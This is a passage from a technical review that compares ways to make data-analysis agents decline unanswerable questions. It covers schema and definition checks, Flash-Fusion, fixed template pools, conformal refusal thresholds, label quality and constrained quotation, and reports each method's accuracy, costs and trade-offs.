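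*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026), which describes an agent for road crash data, acknowledges the same limit. Its validator checks the names in each query against the schema, but a query that passes may still not perform the intended analysis. When every candidate query fails, the errors go back to the model for another attempt. As described earlier, the model may then replace an invented column with a real but wrong one.

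A developer can narrow the gap by giving the code approved definitions as well as column names. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tested this on 100 questions about invented car dealership data. The system has ten approved measures, each with a formula and required filters. Code checks every query against these measures, and checks the links between tables and which dealers the user may see. If a check fails, the model has up to three chances to fix the query or decline.

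On the sales database, the SQL that counts negative amounts would fail this check because it doesn't match any approved formula. The model could still map "return rate" to an approved measure of repeat purchases, and the resulting query would pass.

Pillai's results show the same division. The enforced filters and access rules had no violations with any of four models, but even the strongest model sometimes failed to refuse when a measure had no definition. Supplying the definitions without enforcing the access rules left violations on 35–47% of questions. The lack of violations under enforcement is partly due to the evaluation, which reused the checks that the system had to pass. The full system used about five times as many tokens as plain SQL generation and took 1.3 times as long.

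### Flash-Fusion

*Flash-Fusion* (Patherya, Dhekne and Romero, 2025) applies a similar check to sensor data, such as heart recordings and readings from a bus fleet. Before planning, the system compares the query with a list of 24 supported operations and a profile of the table. The profile lists each column's type and range, and every value in categorical columns. A request for the bus stop with the most boardings fails the check because the table has no boarding counts or fields to derive them from.

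Including the supported operations prevents some false refusals. The heart data has no column for heart rate, but software can calculate it from the spacing between beats. A person's location can't be calculated from accelerometer data, but a model asked to predict it might train a classifier and return a location anyway.

If the query passes, a model builds a plan from the supported operations. Code checks that the columns exist and have the right types, that any named category appears in the data, and that each step has the inputs it needs. It then runs prewritten operations instead of code the model writes.

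One test question was whether the northern half of a bus route was rougher than the southern half. The system split the readings at the median latitude and compared the average variance in acceleration, which was 0.37 in the north and 0.16 in the south. The system named this measure in its answer, but the choice was an interpretation of "rougher". Patherya and colleagues state that the check "guarantees grounding, not intent".

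They tested the system on 60 questions and two paraphrases of each. Their strongest comparison was ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and running code, with an added instruction to decline unanswerable questions.

| System | Accuracy | Time per query | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Fusion | 92.2% | 3.3 s | $0.0002 |
| Flash-Fusion without reused plans | 93.9% | 5.6 s | $0.0019 |
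| ReAct | 76.1% | 21.2 s | $0.0011 |

With only an instruction to decline, ReAct scored above 95% on the unanswerable questions, so Flash-Fusion's 16-point lead doesn't measure better refusal. ReAct lost most of its points on predictions and multi-step questions, where it scored below 70%. The researchers never removed the scope check alone, so its contribution is unknown. The test had only 12 distinct unanswerable questions, and the example they give asks about female subjects in data that doesn't record sex and has no similar field an agent might mistakenly use instead. Flash-Fusion's low cost comes from reusing earlier plans, since it cost more than ReAct without them.

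### A fixed pool of questions

A stricter design doesn't let the model write a query or a plan. *Never the Number* (August 2026) describes one such system, which ran for about two years and served retail sales staff. Its rule is that a model may influence which question the system answers, but never the value it returns.

The system holds a few thousand question templates, such as one for the stock of a product in a city. A person who knows the database has linked each template to a table, a set of columns and a method of calculation. A query then goes through these steps:

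1. The model talks with the user to collect the details, such as the product, place and date.
2. Code looks for a template that fits them. If none does, the system asks for more details or suggests the nearest questions it can answer.
3. The system restates the question in ordinary language, and the user confirms it.
4. Code turns the confirmed question into SQL, and the database calculates the value.

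On the sales database, "Total order amount by region in Q3" would match a template. The return-rate question would not, because nobody could have written SQL for it. The system can therefore refuse it without relying on the model to notice the missing data.

This design guarantees that no model made up the value and that the same confirmed question always produces the same SQL. The guarantee extends to the reply only if code also inserts the number into the sentence. The design doesn't guarantee that the user read the confirmation carefully or that the template's author chose the right column. An error in a template gives every user the same wrong answer without warning.

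The fixed pool can also expose a problem that generated SQL would hide. In one example, a user asks for sales across two classes of store, but some stores belong to both, so adding the two totals would count those stores twice. The system has no template for the combination, so it asks the user to choose one class. But this means the user can't get a combined total that counts each store once.

The system can't answer any new kind of question until someone writes a template for it. *Never the Number* therefore recommends the design only where users can't check the SQL, their questions repeat, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. An analyst who knows the data, keeps asking new kinds of question and can check SQL would be better off with a model that writes it freely.

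The paper gives no accuracy figures, and the team never recorded how often the system answered directly, asked for details or redirected the user. An agent that could use tools and write its own SQL eventually replaced the system. The paper suggests that future systems use templates for the questions they fit and an agent for the rest. This would cover the questions that templates miss, but it would send the return-rate question to the agent, which might invent an answer, so the agent would still need a field check.

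### Conformal refusal

Conformal refusal accepts any question but withholds any answer whose confidence score is below a threshold. The developer chooses the highest acceptable error rate, and a set of questions with known answers determines the threshold.

The score can be based on how often a model's repeated answers to a question agree. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which a model writes 50 SQL queries for each question and code groups those that return the same result. The score is the share of usable queries that fall in the largest group. If all 50 are usable and 40 agree, the score is 0.8.

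Suppose the developer has n labeled questions, and W of them would get a wrong answer at a given threshold. The rule is to use the lowest threshold at which that number, and the number at every higher threshold, satisfies

(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the chosen limit. The added 1 treats the next question as if the system will get it wrong. With 99 labeled questions and a limit of 10%, at most 9 wrong answers may pass. In this made-up example, the threshold would be 0.7:

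| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (W + 1) / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 17 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 81 | 12 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 52 | 4 | 5% |

The limit applies to all questions, and refusals count as harmless. Of the 70 answers users would see, 9 (13%) are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a variant that limits the error rate among the answers given, which is closer to what users care about.

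The guarantee is also an average, and it holds only if new questions resemble the labeled ones. A threshold set on questions from sales managers may not work for questions from the finance department. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) adds that a system that refuses every question satisfies the limit, so the guarantee doesn't show that a system is useful.

A weak model must refuse often to meet this kind of guarantee. Liu and colleagues cite a result that if a model would get a share μ of questions wrong without refusing, a method that guarantees an error limit α must refuse at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of them. Suppose the sales agent answers all of 100 questions, including 20 that are unanswerable, and gets 8 of the other 80 wrong. Then μ is 28%, and an α of 10% requires at least 20 refusals.

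Those refusals may not fall on the unanswerable questions. If the model reads negative amounts as returns in all 50 attempts, the score is 1 and the answer passes at any threshold. The developer should therefore include unanswerable questions in the labeled set and count every answer to them as wrong. Liu and colleagues used only questions that had a reference query, so their results cover wrong answers but not missed refusals.

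### The error rate depends on the labels

Researchers usually label an answer by running the generated SQL and a reference query on one database and comparing the results. Different queries can return the same result by chance. On the sales database, for example, a count of orders equals a count of customers if each customer has placed exactly one order.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with a stricter one that runs both queries on dozens of databases with the same schema. They set thresholds for four SQL models using the ordinary labels and a limit of 10%. Under the stricter labels, the error rates were 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points higher. Two SQL experts then judged the answers from two of the models without seeing either set of labels.

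| Model | Ordinary labels | Stricter labels | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

A developer who relied on the ordinary labels to promise a 10% error rate would have had an actual rate of nearly 20%. The stricter labels were also unsafe to rely on, because they gave a figure that was too low for one model and too high for the other. Some of the reference queries were wrong too. One searched for a student named "timmothy", but the database stored the name with a capital letter, so the query found nothing and the model's correct answer was counted as an error.

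The rule for setting the threshold is sound, but it can only limit what the labels count as an error. For the sales agent, someone who knows the data should label the questions, which is slow. With fewer than nine labeled questions (n), a 10% limit would block every answer, because 1 / (n + 1) alone would exceed 10%.

### Correct answers lost to strict checks

Venkat and Anjali studied a production system that combines code checks with agreement among five answers from GPT-5.1. The checks look for problems such as missing tables, links between columns that share few values, and numbers in the reply that don't appear in the results. The system withheld 35.7% of the correct answers on BIRD and 49.0% on Spider when it used its original score. One cause was a checklist score that fell to zero if the reply made any unsupported claim, even in commentary around a correct answer.

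They then set a new rule before collecting the Spider answers. The system shows an answer without a warning if at least four of the five attempts agree and no check finds a problem. It withholds the answer if two or fewer agree or a serious check fails. Otherwise, it shows the answer with a warning. This cut the share of correct answers that were withheld on Spider to 8.8%. Of the answers shown without a warning, 95.7% were correct, compared with 92.6% of all answers.

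Agreement alone separated right from wrong answers about as well as agreement combined with the checks. The checks can still show what is wrong with an answer, but a developer should count how many correct answers each one blocks. The accuracy figures depend on labels from another model, and people checked only ten of the Spider answers.

### Forcing quotations to match the source

When a model answers from documents, code can force its quotations to be exact. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces an opening bracket. From then until the model closes the bracket, code gives a probability of zero to every token that wouldn't continue an exact passage from the documents.

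With this constraint, 98–100% of quotations were exact. Without it, the share fell as low as 37% for one model on medical documents. In another case, a document described a test open to "anyone irrespective of experience", and the unconstrained model quoted this as "anyone in the general public".

The researchers also tested refusal on 1,420 questions about aviation and space, about a quarter of them unanswerable. The prompt told the models to reply "No answer" if the text lacked the evidence. These are approximate values for refusal recall, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures:

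| Model | One passage: free → constrained | Five passages: free → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% → 57% | 43% → 43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56% → 54% | 50% → 51% |
| Mistral Nemo | 41% → 30% | 26% → 21% |

Refusal, which was not very good to begin with, stayed about the same for two of the models and got worse for Mistral Nemo. The paper reports combined precision and recall scores of about 0.9, but these seem to treat answering as the positive result, and a system that answered every question would score 0.86.

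The constraint doesn't improve refusal because the model still chooses which passage to quote. If asked how long wholesale customers have to return an order, it could accurately quote "30 days" from a paragraph about payment, which doesn't answer the question.

This method requires control over how the model selects tokens, which hosted models don't usually allow. A simpler alternative is to search the documents for each quotation after the model replies and block the answer if any quotation isn't found.

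### Cost, coverage and the faults each method catches

| Method | Faults it can catch | Faults it misses | Valid questions it gives up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal template | Any fault the model notices | Faults it overlooks or ignores | Varies with the model and wording | Extra tokens in each prompt |
| Field check | Invented columns | Real columns with the wrong meaning | Those where the model lists a calculated result as a column | One short model call |
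| Approved definitions | Unapproved formulas, links and filters | A term matched to the wrong definition | Those that need a measure nobody has defined | Writing definitions; about five times the tokens in GROUND |
| Fixed question pool | Any question outside the pool | Template errors and careless confirmation | All new kinds of question | Writing the templates; an extra turn for the user |
| Conformal refusal | Answers that vary between attempts | Mistakes the model repeats | More as the limit gets stricter | Labeled questions and up to 50 attempts per query |
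| Constrained quotation | Altered or invented quotations | Genuine quotations that don't answer the question | Few in these tests | Roughly three to six times as long with longer texts |

The template is the least reliable of these methods, but it is the only one that covers every kind of unanswerable query. For example, "Who are our best customers?" is ambiguous, but it passes the field check, which looks only at column names, because the database has columns for both meanings of "best". The template can include an instruction to show both rankings.

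For the sales agent, the field check is the easiest to add, and approved definitions are worth writing for the measures employees request most often. A fixed pool makes sense only if most questions repeat. A new agent won't have enough carefully labeled questions to set a threshold for conformal refusal.

Code can also print the model's list of facts and columns under every answer, which makes a wrong substitute easier to notice. An employee who sees "Returned orders: orders.amount below zero" may know that those amounts are billing corrections, even if the model and the field check both failed to catch the mistake.
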